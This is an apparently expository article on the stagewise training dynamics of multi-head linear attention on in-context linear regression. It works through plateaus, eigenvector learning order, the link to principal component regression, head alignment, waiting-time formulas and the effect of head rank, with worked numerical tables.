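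Every fixed point with a missing eigenvector is a saddle if some head still has all its weights at zero. Setting that head's value weight to $\varepsilon$ and its key and query to $\varepsilon e_d$, where $e_d$ is a missing eigenvector, lowers the loss by about $2\lambda_d^2\varepsilon^3$. Setting the value weight to $-\varepsilon$ instead raises the loss by the same amount. For $\lambda_d = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss changes by only 0.00008.

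### Five functions out of sixteen

From small initial weights, training passes near only $D+1$ of the $2^D$ functions. The four-head run starts with no eigenvectors learned, then adds $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$ in turn. It never plateaus at other subsets, such as $e_2$ alone or $e_1$ with $e_4$, although the gradient is zero there too. The order follows the size of the eigenvalues because an inactive head grows fastest along the unlearned eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues derived this sequence from an approximation to the training equations and checked it in simulations, but did not prove it for every random initialization. A second test used eight-dimensional inputs and nine rank-one heads, which gives 256 functions where the gradient is zero. The loss curves had plateaus at the eight levels predicted for zero to seven learned eigenvectors before reaching the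 final level.

The heads also divide up the eigenvectors more neatly than the fixed-point conditions require. Two heads could share $e_1$, or each could mix $e_1$ and $e_2$ in such a way that their sum is still correct. In the simulations, each active head instead took one eigenvector, with weights close to

$$k_d = q_d = v_d\, e_d, \qquad v_d = c_d^{1/3},$$

up to sign changes that cancel in the product. The strength $c_d$ is then a product of three equal factors, one each from the value, the key and the query. In the four-head run these factors are 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95, so the heads for weak directions end up with the largest weights. Among all weight settings that produce the same $M$, this one has the smallest sum of squares, as Zhang and colleagues proved. Someone who knew only the function on a plateau could not infer this arrangement. It comes from starting with small weights.

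### Principal component regression

After $m$ drops, the layer's prediction is

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{d=1}^{m} c_d\,(\beta\cdot e_d)(e_d\cdot x_q) .$$

In a very long prompt, $c_d$ approaches $1/\lambda_d$ and $\beta\cdot e_d$ approaches $\lambda_d\,(w\cdot e_d)$. The eigenvalues cancel, leaving

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{d=1}^{m} (w\cdot e_d)(e_d\cdot x_q) .$$

The layer applies the correct rule to the part of the query input that lies along the first $m$ principal components and ignores the rest. This gives the same prediction as principal component regression, an old statistical method for inputs with many correlated coordinates. The method finds the first $m$ principal components, which are the directions in which the inputs vary most, and fits the outputs by least squares to the inputs' coordinates along them. Because these coordinates are uncorrelated, the method can fit each slope separately,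 as the average product of output and coordinate divided by the average squared coordinate.

Consider a prompt with four examples and three input coordinates:

| Example | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden rule is $w = (1, -1, 2)$. The three coordinates are uncorrelated in this prompt and have average squares of 9, 4 and 1, so the principal components are the coordinate axes, in that order. Averaging output times input gives $\beta = (9, -4, 2)$. For the first coordinate, the average is $(9 + 9 + 21 - 3)/4 = 9$. Dividing each entry of $\beta$ by the average square of its coordinate gives slopes of 1, −1 and 2.

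Suppose the query input is $(2, 1, 1)$, for which the correct answer is 3. With one component, the prediction is $1\times 2 = 2$. With two, it is $2 - 1 = 1$, and with all three, it is $2 - 1 + 2 = 3$. Adding the second component makes this prediction worse because the two contributions missing from the first prediction, −1 and 2, partly cancel each other. Across many prompts, such cancellations average out, since the components of $w$ are independent with mean zero. Each new component therefore lowers the average error even though it raises the error on some prompts.

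A linear attention layer with strengths 1/9, 1/4 and 1 on the three axes does the same arithmetic. It computes $\beta$ from the examples, but its directions and divisors are set by the weights and are the same for every prompt. Ordinary principal component regression computes them from the examples too. The two methods happen to agree exactly on this prompt. If we remove the fourth example, least squares can still recover $w$ from the other three and answer 3. But the average $\beta$ becomes roughly $(13, -4.67, 2.33)$, and the layer, with its strengths fixed, predicts 4.06.

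With 31 examples and the eigenvalues of the four-head run, the strengths are below the exact inverses. On average, the fully trained layer reproduces 90% of the correct contribution along $e_1$, 88% along $e_2$, 84% along $e_3$ and 74% along $e_4$. The contributions along weak directions shrink most because variation along the strong directions adds noise to the small coordinates of $\beta$ along the weak ones.

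### The loss on each plateau

When $M$ has the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, the loss is a sum of separate terms. A direction with strength $c$ contributes

$$\lambda_d - 2\lambda_d^2\, c + \lambda_d a_d\, c^2 .$$

At $c = 0$ this equals $\lambda_d$. The minimum is at $c = \lambda_d/a_d$, which is the strength $c_d$ found above, and the contribution there is $\lambda_d - \lambda_d^3/a_d$. Substituting the formula for $a_d$ and adding up all directions gives the loss after $m$ drops:

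$$L_m = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \lambda_d\left[1 + \frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N}\right]^{-1} .$$

In the four-head run the trace is 1. For the first eigenvalue, 0.4, the fraction in the bracket is $3.5/31$, or about 0.113. The first drop is therefore $0.4/1.113 = 0.359$, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.641. The remaining levels follow in the same way:

| Directions learned | Eigenvalue added | Loss with 31 examples | Loss in very long prompts | Loss averaged over 1 to 31 examples |
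|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.641 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.377 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.38 |

In very long prompts, each drop in loss equals the eigenvalue of the direction learned, and the loss on a plateau is the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions not yet learned. With 31 examples, each drop is somewhat smaller than the eigenvalue. The errors remaining in the four directions are 0.041, 0.037, 0.032 and 0.026, and they add up to the final loss. They are similar in size, but the last is about a quarter of its direction's initial contribution to the loss, while the first is only a tenth.

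In the six runs by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus were close to these levels. The comparison is visual, with no measured error, but the levels are far enough apart that a wrong order would be obvious. If the second head had learned $e_3$ instead of $e_2$, the third plateau would have been at 0.47 instead of 0.38. The timing of the drops varied much more between runs, especially for the later drops. In the eight-dimensional test, the later levels are closer together, with only about 0.03 between the last two, so the loss curve alone is weaker evidence about which direction the layer learned last.

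*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) separately derives the same prediction and the same loss on each plateau, apart from a factor of one half in its definition of the loss. It treats training as an alternation between two steps, in which inactive heads compete to activate and then the active heads minimise the loss among themselves. In its simulations, the singular values of $M$, which for these weights are the strengths of the learned directions, rose one after another to the predicted values. This is a more direct test than the loss curve because it checks the layer's function itself.

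Each plateau is also the best result that a layer restricted to $m$ directions could achieve. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, derived the lowest possible loss for linear attention whose combined key-query matrix is symmetric and has limited rank. Without noise, and with task vectors that vary equally in all directions, their formula is the same as the one for $L_m$. For this task the assumption of symmetry is not even necessary. The loss can be written as

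$$L = L_D + \left\| A^{1/2} M \Lambda^{1/2} - A^{-1/2}\Lambda^{3/2} \right\|_F^2 ,$$

and a classical theorem on approximating matrices implies that the best $M$ of rank $m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries of the diagonal matrix on the right. Those entries belong to the $m$ largest eigenvalues.

Li and colleagues tested their formula by training layers with rank limits of 1, 5, 10 and 20 on 20-dimensional regression. The task vectors varied unequally across directions and the inputs varied equally, the reverse of the four-head run. They took the best of 20 runs for each setting, and the losses matched the theory. Those layers had reached the limit of what they could express. The four-head layer has enough heads for a better solution from the start, but it stops temporarily at the same kind of solution before reaching the better one.

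### Scoring the prediction at every position

So far the loss has included only the prediction for the query, which comes after all 31 examples. Language models, by contrast, are trained to make a prediction at every position in the text. The equivalent here is to predict the output of every example after the first from the examples before it, as well as the output for the query. The same weights then have to work with any number of examples from 1 to 31.

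The theory needs only one change. The prompt length enters the training equations through the matrix $A$, and there only as $1/N$. Averaging over lengths therefore replaces $1/N$ with its average:

$$L_m = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \lambda_d\left[1 + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{N}\right]\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{\lambda_d}\right)\right]^{-1} .$$

When lengths from 1 to 31 are equally common, this average is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{31})/31$, or about 0.130, compared with 0.032 when every prompt has 31 examples. The layer therefore learns the strengths that would suit prompts of about 7.7 examples, even though the average prompt has 16. Prompts with three examples or fewer account for almost half of the average.

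The last column of the table gives the resulting losses. When Zhang and colleagues trained the four-head layer this way, the curves had the same stepwise shape and the plateaus matched the new levels. The final loss of 0.38 is much higher than before, partly because it includes predictions from very few examples, which no method could make accurately. The compromise also raises the error on long prompts. After 31 examples, the expected error is about 0.21 with the strengths learned for all lengths, compared with 0.14 for a layer trained only on that length.

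### A model stopped early

If training stops on the third plateau, when two heads are active, a layer with separate keys and queries has fully learned two directions and hardly learned the others. For a query input in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, it already gives the same answer as the fully trained layer. Later drops don't change the strength $c_d$ of a learned direction, because it does not depend on which other directions the layer has learned. For a query along $e_3$, the output is close to zero whatever the examples are. Merged attention on inputs with white covariance, by contrast, learns all directions together, so partway through its single drop it computes a blurred version of the final solution.

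The stopped layer therefore runs a complete algorithm, principal component regression with two components. A layer with only two heads would compute the same function at the end of its training. In their later paper on simplicity bias, Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that for any fixed point of a network with $H-1$ units, a network with $H$ units has a fixed point that computes the same function. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, including a softmax head. In linear attention, adding a head whose weights are all zero produces such a fixed point. Training does not necessarily reach these fixed points.

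This reading applies to plateaus. If training stops during a drop, one more direction has a strength between zero and its final value, so the components cannot be usefully counted in whole numbers. The loss alone also does not identify the algorithm. In the four-head layer trained only on full prompts, two directions are still missing at a loss of 0.38. When the same layer is trained on every position, 0.38 is the final loss and all four heads are active.

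## How an inactive head picks a direction, and when it grows

During a plateau, the weights of the inactive heads slowly grow and turn. By the time one of these heads causes the next drop in loss, its key and query vectors both point along the strongest direction that the layer has not learned. The training equations for a single head explain why these vectors align with that direction and roughly how long it takes.

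### How a small head turns

Every head's update depends on the matrix $G$, which records how the remaining error correlates with the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$. When all weights are small, $G$ is almost exactly $\Lambda^2$. A head's contribution to the output is a product of three weights, so weights of about 0.01 contribute about one millionth. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced $G$ with $\Lambda^2$ to describe the first plateau:

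$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = k^\top \Lambda^2 q, \qquad \tau\frac{dk}{dt} = v\,\Lambda^2 q, \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = v\,\Lambda^2 k .$$

The dropped terms are fifth order in the weights. Heads influence one another only through the output, so at this stage each head develops as if it were the only one.

Consider the components of $k$ and $q$ along one eigenvector $e_d$. Since $\Lambda^2$ multiplies $e_d$ by $\lambda_d^2$,

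$$\tau\frac{d}{dt}(k\cdot e_d) = \lambda_d^2\, v\,(q\cdot e_d), \qquad \tau\frac{d}{dt}(q\cdot e_d) = \lambda_d^2\, v\,(k\cdot e_d).$$

Adding the two equations gives an equation for the sum of the two components alone, with the solution

$$(k+q)\cdot e_d\,\Big|_{t} = (k+q)\cdot e_d\,\Big|_{0}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_d^2}{\tau}\int_0^t v(t')\,dt'\right).$$

Subtracting them gives the same formula for the difference $k-q$, but with a minus sign in the exponent. If $v$ is positive, the sum grows and the difference shrinks, so the key and query become equal. If $v$ is negative, they become opposite. The product $v\,kq^\top$ is the same in both cases, and the head's contribution has the right sign.

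The integral of $v$ is the same for every direction. Only the factor $\lambda_d^2$ in the exponent differs, so the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. The formula also shows how closely the head aligns with that eigenvector. Suppose a head in the four-head run already points mostly along $e_1$ and then grows a hundredfold. Its component along $e_1$ grows by a factor of 100, and its component along $e_d$ by $100^{(\lambda_d/\lambda_1)^2}$, which is about 13, 3.2 and 1.3 for $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$. If the components along $e_1$ and $e_2$ were equal before, the $e_2$ component is now 13% of the $e_1$ component. After ten-thousandfold growth it would be less than 2%. Smaller initial weights grow by a larger factor before the loss drops, so they produce better alignment.

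A randomly initialised head may have to shrink before it can grow. If the value weight $v$ is positive but $k^\top\Lambda^2 q$ is negative, $v$ falls and the key and query get shorter until either $v$ or $k^\top\Lambda^2 q$ changes sign. The two then have the same sign and reinforce each other. Their product, $v\,k^\top\Lambda^2 q$, never decreases under the early equations, and it equals the average product of the head's output and the correct answer. Among heads with the same sum of squared weights, it is largest when the value, key and query have equal size and the key and query both lie along $e_1$.

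Early alignment also occurs outside attention. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) studies networks in which multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, with $L$ greater than 2. A rank-one head is one such network, with $L=3$. The paper likewise works with the correlation between the network's output and a fixed vector.

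### Why learned directions stop mattering

After the layer has learned the first $m$ eigenvectors, $G$ is close to $\Lambda^2$ with those directions removed. The inactive heads follow the same early equations, with this matrix in place of $\Lambda^2$. Their components along $e_1,\dots,e_m$ now have a growth rate of zero. The component along $e_{m+1}$ grows fastest because $e_{m+1}$ now has the largest eigenvalue in $G$, so the next head turns towards it.

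The layer still makes errors along the learned directions, since $\beta$ is a noisy average in a short prompt. But the active heads already have the best strength for each of these directions. A small change in any head's weights could not reduce these errors, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Once the layer has learned all $D$ directions, $G$ is zero and any spare heads stop growing.

### The value, key and query grow together

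The alignment result describes the direction of a head's key and query. A conservation law ties their lengths to the size of the value weight. Multiply the equation for $v$ by $2v$, and take the dot product of the other two equations with $2k$ and $2q$. The right-hand sides are identical:

$$\tau\frac{d(v^2)}{dt} = \tau\frac{d\|k\|^2}{dt} = \tau\frac{d\|q\|^2}{dt} = 2v\,k^\top G\,q .$$

The differences $\|k\|^2 - v^2$ and $\|q\|^2 - v^2$ therefore stay constant in each head, just as $a^2-b^2$ does in a linear network with two weights instead of three. This result is exact, and Zhang and colleagues showed that it holds for any loss function under gradient flow.

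The law only weakly ties the key's length to the value weight in a head that has not yet grown. If a head starts with $v = 0.01$ and a key of length 0.02, the difference of squares is 0.0003, and the key is twice as large as the value weight. When $v$ reaches 0.1, the same difference gives a key length of only 0.1015. By the time the head is active, with a value weight above 1, the two sizes are practically equal, because small initialisation makes the constant difference negligible.

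### One equation for one head

A head near the end of a plateau thus has a key and a query of nearly equal size, both nearly along one eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues turned these approximate facts into an ansatz. During plateau $m+1$ and the drop that follows it, they assumed that

- the first $m$ heads have their final weights, each on its own eigenvector;
- the next head has $k = q = v\,e_{m+1}$ exactly, with only its size $v$ changing;
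- all the other heads are zero.

With these weights, the new head contributes $v^3 e_{m+1}e_{m+1}^\top$ to the layer's combined matrix. Insert this into $G$, and the three equations for the head become the same equation. Writing $\lambda$ for $\lambda_{m+1}$,

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5 .$$

The first term drives the growth. It contains $v^2$ because each of the head's three weights grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The second term is the effect of the head's own output, which reduces the error that it is learning to correct. For the strongest direction in the four-head run, the equation is

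$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.16\,v^2 - 0.0712\,v^5 .$$

At $v = 0.1$ the second term is about two thousand times smaller than the first. The first head grows until the two terms balance at $v = 1.31$, its final size.

Separating the variables gives the time $t$ as an explicit function of $v$, involving logarithms and an arctangent. That function has no simple inverse, so Zhang and colleagues solved the equation numerically to plot $v$ against time. A much simpler formula is enough on the plateau.

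### The length of the wait

While $v$ is small, only the first term counts. The equation $\tau\,dv/dt = \lambda^2v^2$ has the solution

$$\frac{1}{v(t)} = \frac{1}{v_0} - \frac{\lambda^2 t}{\tau},$$

where $v_0$ is the head's size when the plateau begins and $t$ is the time since then. The right-hand side reaches zero, and $v$ would become infinite, at

$$t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2 v_0} .$$

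The $v^5$ term prevents the infinity, but it only matters near the end, so the formula still estimates the plateau's length well. For a head that starts at 0.02 on the strongest direction, the formula predicts a wait of about $312\tau$. Under the full equation, the head has learned 10% of the direction's final strength after $303\tau$ and 90% after $312\tau$, so almost the entire stage is waiting.

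With an initial scale of 0.01, a merged head's plateau lasted about $24\tau$, whereas a separate head's lasts $625\tau$. The plateau's length is proportional to $1/v_0$ for a separate head and to the logarithm of $1/v_0$ for a merged one. Jacot and colleagues found the same difference between three-layer and two-layer linear networks. Zhang and colleagues made the connection explicit by rewriting each rank-one head as a three-layer convolutional linear network that takes the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$ as its input.

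The waiting time also scales as $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If inactive heads had the same size at the start of every plateau, the waits for eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would be proportional to 6.25, 11.1, 25 and 100. Heads therefore tend to learn directions with larger eigenvalues first, and later plateaus tend to be longer, as they were in the simulations.

The 16 to 1 ratio between the last wait and the first is only a guide, however, because $v_0$ is the head's size at the start of its own plateau, and the head may have grown considerably during the earlier plateaus. Predicting the actual length of a later plateau requires knowing how the remaining heads developed while another head was becoming active.

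### Why the heads do not all grow at once

On the first plateau every head turns towards $e_1$, but the heads don't all learn it together, because growth at a rate proportional to $v^2$ greatly enlarges small differences in starting size.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Take two heads that are already aligned with a direction of eigenvalue 0.4, one with size 0.02 and the other with size 0.01. Until the first takes off, each follows $1/v = 1/v_0 - 0.16\,t/\tau$:

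| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Larger head | Smaller head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 26 |
| 312 | active | 0.020 | – |

When the larger head starts to grow rapidly, the smaller one has only doubled. The larger head then learns the whole contribution along $e_1$, which removes that direction from $G$ and leaves nothing for the smaller head to learn there. The smaller head begins the second plateau with a value weight of about 0.02.

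In a two-layer linear network, the weights of every hidden unit grow exponentially at the same rate, so two units that start in the ratio 2 to 1 keep that ratio. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller is already at 0.5. All units then take part in learning the same direction, as the eight merged heads did. According to the later paper on simplicity bias by Zhang and colleagues, the strength of the directions separates the stages in linear networks, while in linear attention with separate keys and queries, it is mainly the unequal starting sizes of the heads.

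That paper derives a general version of the two-head example. It considers units whose output is a value weight times a quadratic expression in the unit's other weights. A head has this form because its key multiplies its query. If the initial weights are random with a small scale $\epsilon$, all the other units are still of order $\epsilon$ when one unit reaches order one. The derivation uses the early equations, in which units do not affect one another, and covers the escape from the saddle at zero. For later saddles, the paper applies the same reasoning to the units that remain small.

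The explanation leads to two predictions that distinguish attention from linear networks, and Zhang and colleagues tested both in simulations with three directions to learn. One is that adding heads should shorten the plateaus in attention. If many heads start with random sizes, the gaps between neighbouring sizes are small, so the next head is not far behind when the first starts to grow quickly. In the example above, a second head that started at 0.019 instead of 0.01 would be at about 0.3 by the end of the first drop, and the second plateau would be short. In the simulations, adding heads did shorten the plateaus of linear attention, while adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference.

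The other prediction concerns directions of equal strength. A linear network should learn them all together, and in the simulations it had no plateau after the initial one. Linear attention still had several plateaus, though shorter ones, because its heads started with different sizes. The earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a similar test with eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Rank-one heads could still produce a plateau between two equally strong directions, but it did not appear with some random seeds.

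When two eigenvalues are equal, a head's components along their eigenvectors grow by the same factor, so the head keeps its initial direction within the plane they span. After the head has learned that direction, only the perpendicular direction in that plane remains in $G$, and the next head learns it.

### Why later drops vary more between runs

Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing differences in timing between the six runs to $v_0$, which depends on the random initial weights and on all the training since.

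Such differences matter so much here because, in the waiting formula, the wait is proportional to $1/v_0$, so starting at 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles it. If growth were exponential, the same change would lengthen the wait for a mode of strength 1 by less than a fifth. The added delay also depends on the direction. It is $312\tau$ for an eigenvalue of 0.4 and $5000\tau$ for an eigenvalue of 0.1. Any delay in an early drop then shifts all the later ones.

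A head's wait depends on the direction of its key and query as well as their size, because part of each may have become useless. Take a head that begins the second plateau with a value weight of 0.02 and a key and query of the same length. If both vectors lie entirely along $e_2$, the wait is about $556\tau$. If only half their length is along $e_2$ and the rest is along $e_1$, where growth has stopped, the early equations give about $845\tau$. The wait is longer because the head first has to build up its component along $e_2$, and the frozen component doesn't help.

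The four-head layer is especially sensitive to this because it has exactly as many heads as directions. It can't learn the last and weakest direction until the one remaining head grows, however small that head is. In a layer with spare heads, more than one head could learn that direction.

### How well the account matches simulations

Some steps of this account are better supported than others. The conservation law is exact under gradient flow, but the result that small heads turn comes from equations that omit higher-order terms. Using the ansatz means assuming perfect alignment, which a head only approaches, and setting the other inactive heads to exactly zero, even though their sizes determine how long it takes for the next head to grow. Zhang and colleagues justified the ansatz for the later plateaus by induction, assuming that the weights had already reached the expected arrangement,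 and did not bound how errors might build up from one stage to the next.

They then compared the ansatz with training by plotting the value weights of all four heads from one of the six runs together with the numerical solutions of the equation for $v$. The curves nearly coincide, each with a long flat stretch, a steep rise and a level end. This supports the ansatz's predictions for the shape of the growth and the final sizes. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the equation needs a starting size for each head, which for a later plateau results from the earlier dynamics.

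They also compared the key vectors with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, which tests a part of the ansatz that can't be tested from the loss curve alone. Each time the loss dropped, one more key vector grew and matched the next eigenvector, while the keys of the inactive heads stayed near zero.

The equation for $v$ also explains why the plateaus shrank and finally disappeared in the sweep over initial scales. With four heads, a scale of 0.02 means a typical value weight of 0.01. For a head of typical size that is already aligned with the strongest direction, the full equation predicts the following times:

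| Initial scale | Typical value weight | Time until 10% learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $615\tau$ |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | $240\tau$ |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $115\tau$ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $53\tau$ |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | $21\tau$ |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | $6\tau$ |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about $10\tau$ in every row. At the smallest scale, the wait is about sixty times longer than the rise, and the loss curve has a clear step. At the largest scale, the wait is shorter than the rise, so there is no visible plateau. The other heads have also grown substantially by then, and the stages overlap. These numbers are not predictions for individual runs, since the head that grows first is usually larger than average and does not start out aligned. The early equations are also no longer accurate at a scale of 0.8.

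### A proof for heads that start aligned

In their 2026 paper on optimisers, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that gradient flow learns the heads at separate times if the initial key, query and value weight matrices are jointly diagonalisable with $\Lambda$. This strong assumption means that there are as many heads as input dimensions, and that head $j$ starts with its key and query exactly along eigenvector $e_j$. Its value, key and query also start at the same tiny size $\epsilon_j$.

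The proof is short because this arrangement preserves itself. If every head lies on its own eigenvector, so does its gradient, and no head ever acquires a component along another direction. The training equations split into $D$ separate ones:

$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = v_j^2\left(\lambda_j^2 - \lambda_j a_j v_j^3\right), \qquad j = 1,\dots,D,$$

with $\tau = 1$ and $a_j$ the eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]$, as before. Each is the equation that Zhang and colleagues obtained from their ansatz, but here it is exact for all heads at once. Head $j$ becomes active after a time of about $1/(\lambda_j^2\epsilon_j)$.

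All the waits now start at the beginning of training. If every $\epsilon_j$ is 0.01, the heads in the four-head example become active at times of roughly 625, 1,111, 2,500 and 10,000. Halving the initial weights doubles these times but does not change how long each rise takes, so the stages do not overlap if the initial weights are small enough.

The order depends on $\lambda_j^2\epsilon_j$, so stronger directions may not come first. The head on $e_2$ would become active before the head on $e_1$ if it started more than 1.8 times as large. The head on $e_4$ would have to start more than 16 times as large to come first.

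The assumption also means that heads do not have to turn or compete for the same direction, the two processes that make the random case difficult. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be unnecessary under gradient flow, because small random heads align by themselves, but they did not prove the theorem without it. A full proof would have to follow partly aligned heads through every drop and show that the leftover components stay harmless.

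### Stages without competing heads

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, used a different simplification that makes the training equations solvable in closed form. They studied a single linear attention head with two trained matrices, one for the merged key and query and one for the value. The outputs are vectors of the same dimension as the inputs, and the hidden rule in each prompt is a matrix with the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. They assumed that the trained matrices also have these eigenvectors.

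Each direction $d$ then has its own pair of numbers, $p_d$ from the value matrix and $q_d$ from the key-query matrix. If they start out equal, their product $u_d = p_dq_d$ obeys a logistic equation, whose solution is the S-shaped curve known from two-layer linear networks:

$$\tau_d\frac{du_d}{dt} = 2u_d\left(1 - \frac{u_d}{c_d}\right), \qquad \tau_d \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_d^2} .$$

The final value $c_d$ is the same rescaling factor as for a head in the four-head layer. The model also has a conservation law, which keeps the difference between the squared sizes of the two matrices constant. In a simulation with four directions, the learned strengths rose one after another along the predicted curves, and their final values matched the theory to within 0.01. The loss curve had the predicted plateaus and drops.

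With merged attention, the loss in the regression task drops only once because each head uses one value weight for all directions. In Mainali and Teixeira's model, the value matrix has a separate weight for each direction, and each weight has to grow from near zero.

The time to learn a direction is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ in both models, but it depends differently on the initial weights. The dependence is logarithmic in the two-matrix model, because two small numbers multiply each other, and proportional to $1/v_0$ for a rank-one head, where three do. With one head there is also no race, so the eigenvalues determine the order unless the starting values are very unequal. Two directions with the same eigenvalue and starting value are learned together. Since a single head can also produce a loss curve with several steps, such a curve is not enough to show that heads are becoming active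 one at a time.

Training begins with a plateau of this kind only if at least two trained factors multiply each other. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, the value matrix is fixed and only the merged key-query matrix is trained. The training equation is then linear in the weights, and its solution approaches the final weights exponentially along each eigenvector. In that model, the gradient at zero weights is already at full size, so zero is not a saddle and the loss begins to fall immediately.

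## When one head learns several directions

In the four-head layer, each head has one key-query pair and learns one direction, so counting heads, pairs or directions gives the same number. Heads in practical transformers have many key-query pairs. Such a head can learn several directions in quick succession, and most of them leave no clear plateau in the loss curve.

### Several pairs, one value weight

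A head of rank $R$ has $R$ key vectors $k_{i,1},\dots,k_{i,R}$ and $R$ query vectors $q_{i,1},\dots,q_{i,R}$, but still a single value weight $v_i$. The layer's prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\beta\cdot k_{i,r})(q_{i,r}\cdot x_q).$$

A layer of $RH$ rank-one heads has the same number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two formulas differ only because the pairs within a head share a value weight. In practice $RH$ usually equals $D$, which gives the layer just enough pairs to learn every direction.

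With $G$ again standing for the correlations between the remaining error and the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$, gradient flow gives

$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} k_{i,r}^\top G\, q_{i,r}, \qquad \tau\frac{dk_{i,r}}{dt} = v_i\, G\, q_{i,r}, \qquad \tau\frac{dq_{i,r}}{dt} = v_i\, G^\top k_{i,r}.$$

Every key and query update in head $i$ contains the factor $v_i$, so all the key-query pairs in the head grow slowly while $v_i$ is tiny. Once $v_i$ has grown, they can all grow fast, including any that have not yet contributed to the output.

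Zhang and colleagues showed that a rank-$R$ layer has the same $2^D$ resting functions as a rank-one layer, but rank affects how easily training leaves some of them. Suppose a head with value weight $v$ has learned $e_1$ and has a spare key-query pair near zero. Setting both the spare key and query to $\varepsilon e_d$, where $e_d$ is an eigenvector not yet learned, lowers the loss by about $2v\lambda_d^2\varepsilon^2$. For $\lambda_d = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $v = 1.31$, the loss falls by 0.001, compared with 0.00008 for the same step in an inactive head.

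### How soon the next direction follows

For a rough estimate of the time saved, hold the value weight of the active head fixed at $v$. The key and query components along a missing eigenvector then grow exponentially at rate $\lambda_d^2 v/\tau$. If they start at size $s_0$, they become large after about

$$\frac{\tau}{\lambda_d^2 v}\ln\frac{1}{s_0},$$

whereas an inactive head of size $v_0$ needs about $\tau/(\lambda_d^2 v_0)$. The wait inside an active head is logarithmic in the starting size, as in a two-layer linear network, because only two of the three factors are still small.

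The table applies this to the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a rank-four head that has just learned $e_1$ and has a value weight of 1.31. It assumes that every small weight starts at 0.01 and already points along the direction being learned. Times are in units of $\tau$ and run until the layer has learned 10% of the direction's final strength.

| Direction | In a new head | In the active head |
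|---|---|---|
| $e_2$ | 1,100 | 33 |
| $e_3$ | 2,500 | 78 |
| $e_4$ | 9,900 | 330 |

The last column is too pessimistic for the weaker directions, because the value weight keeps rising as the head learns more. In a rank-$R$ head, the conservation law keeps $v_i^2$ nearly equal to the summed squared lengths of all the head's keys. Let $s_d$ be the size of the key component along a learned direction, and of the matching query component. The direction has the correct strength when $v s_d^2 = c_d$. Adding up $s_d^2 = c_d/v$ over the learned directions and setting the total equal to $v^2$ gives

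$$v^3 = \sum_{d\ \text{learned by the head}} c_d .$$

In the example, the value weight would rise from 1.31 with one direction to 1.73 with two, 2.11 with three and 2.56 with all four. The key and query components along $e_1$ would each shrink from 1.31 to 0.94, which keeps that direction's strength unchanged.

A head that grows along $e_1$ also grows somewhat along $e_2$. In a rank-one head, the $e_2$ component is a misalignment that later training removes. A head that can also learn a second direction can build on this component, so the second drop in loss may follow the first without a pause.

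The quick succession ends once the head has corrected $R$ directions. It can't correct more, because the product of its $R$ keys and $R$ queries is a matrix of rank at most $R$. The next direction needs another head, whose value weight is still tiny, so learning it again takes a long time.

### Plateaus at multiples of the rank

Zhang and colleagues repeated their eight-dimensional, nine-head test with higher ranks, changing nothing else. Each prompt had 31 examples. The eigenvalues were proportional to $1/d$ and added to 1, so they ranged from 0.37 to 0.05. The researchers trained each version from six random starting points and scaled the initial keys and queries so that their combined length did not depend on the rank.

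| Directions learned | Predicted loss | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | plateau | plateau | plateau |
| 1 | 0.671 | plateau | brief or none | brief or none |
| 2 | 0.519 | plateau | plateau | brief or none |
| 3 | 0.424 | plateau | brief or none | brief or none |
| 4 | 0.358 | plateau | plateau | plateau |
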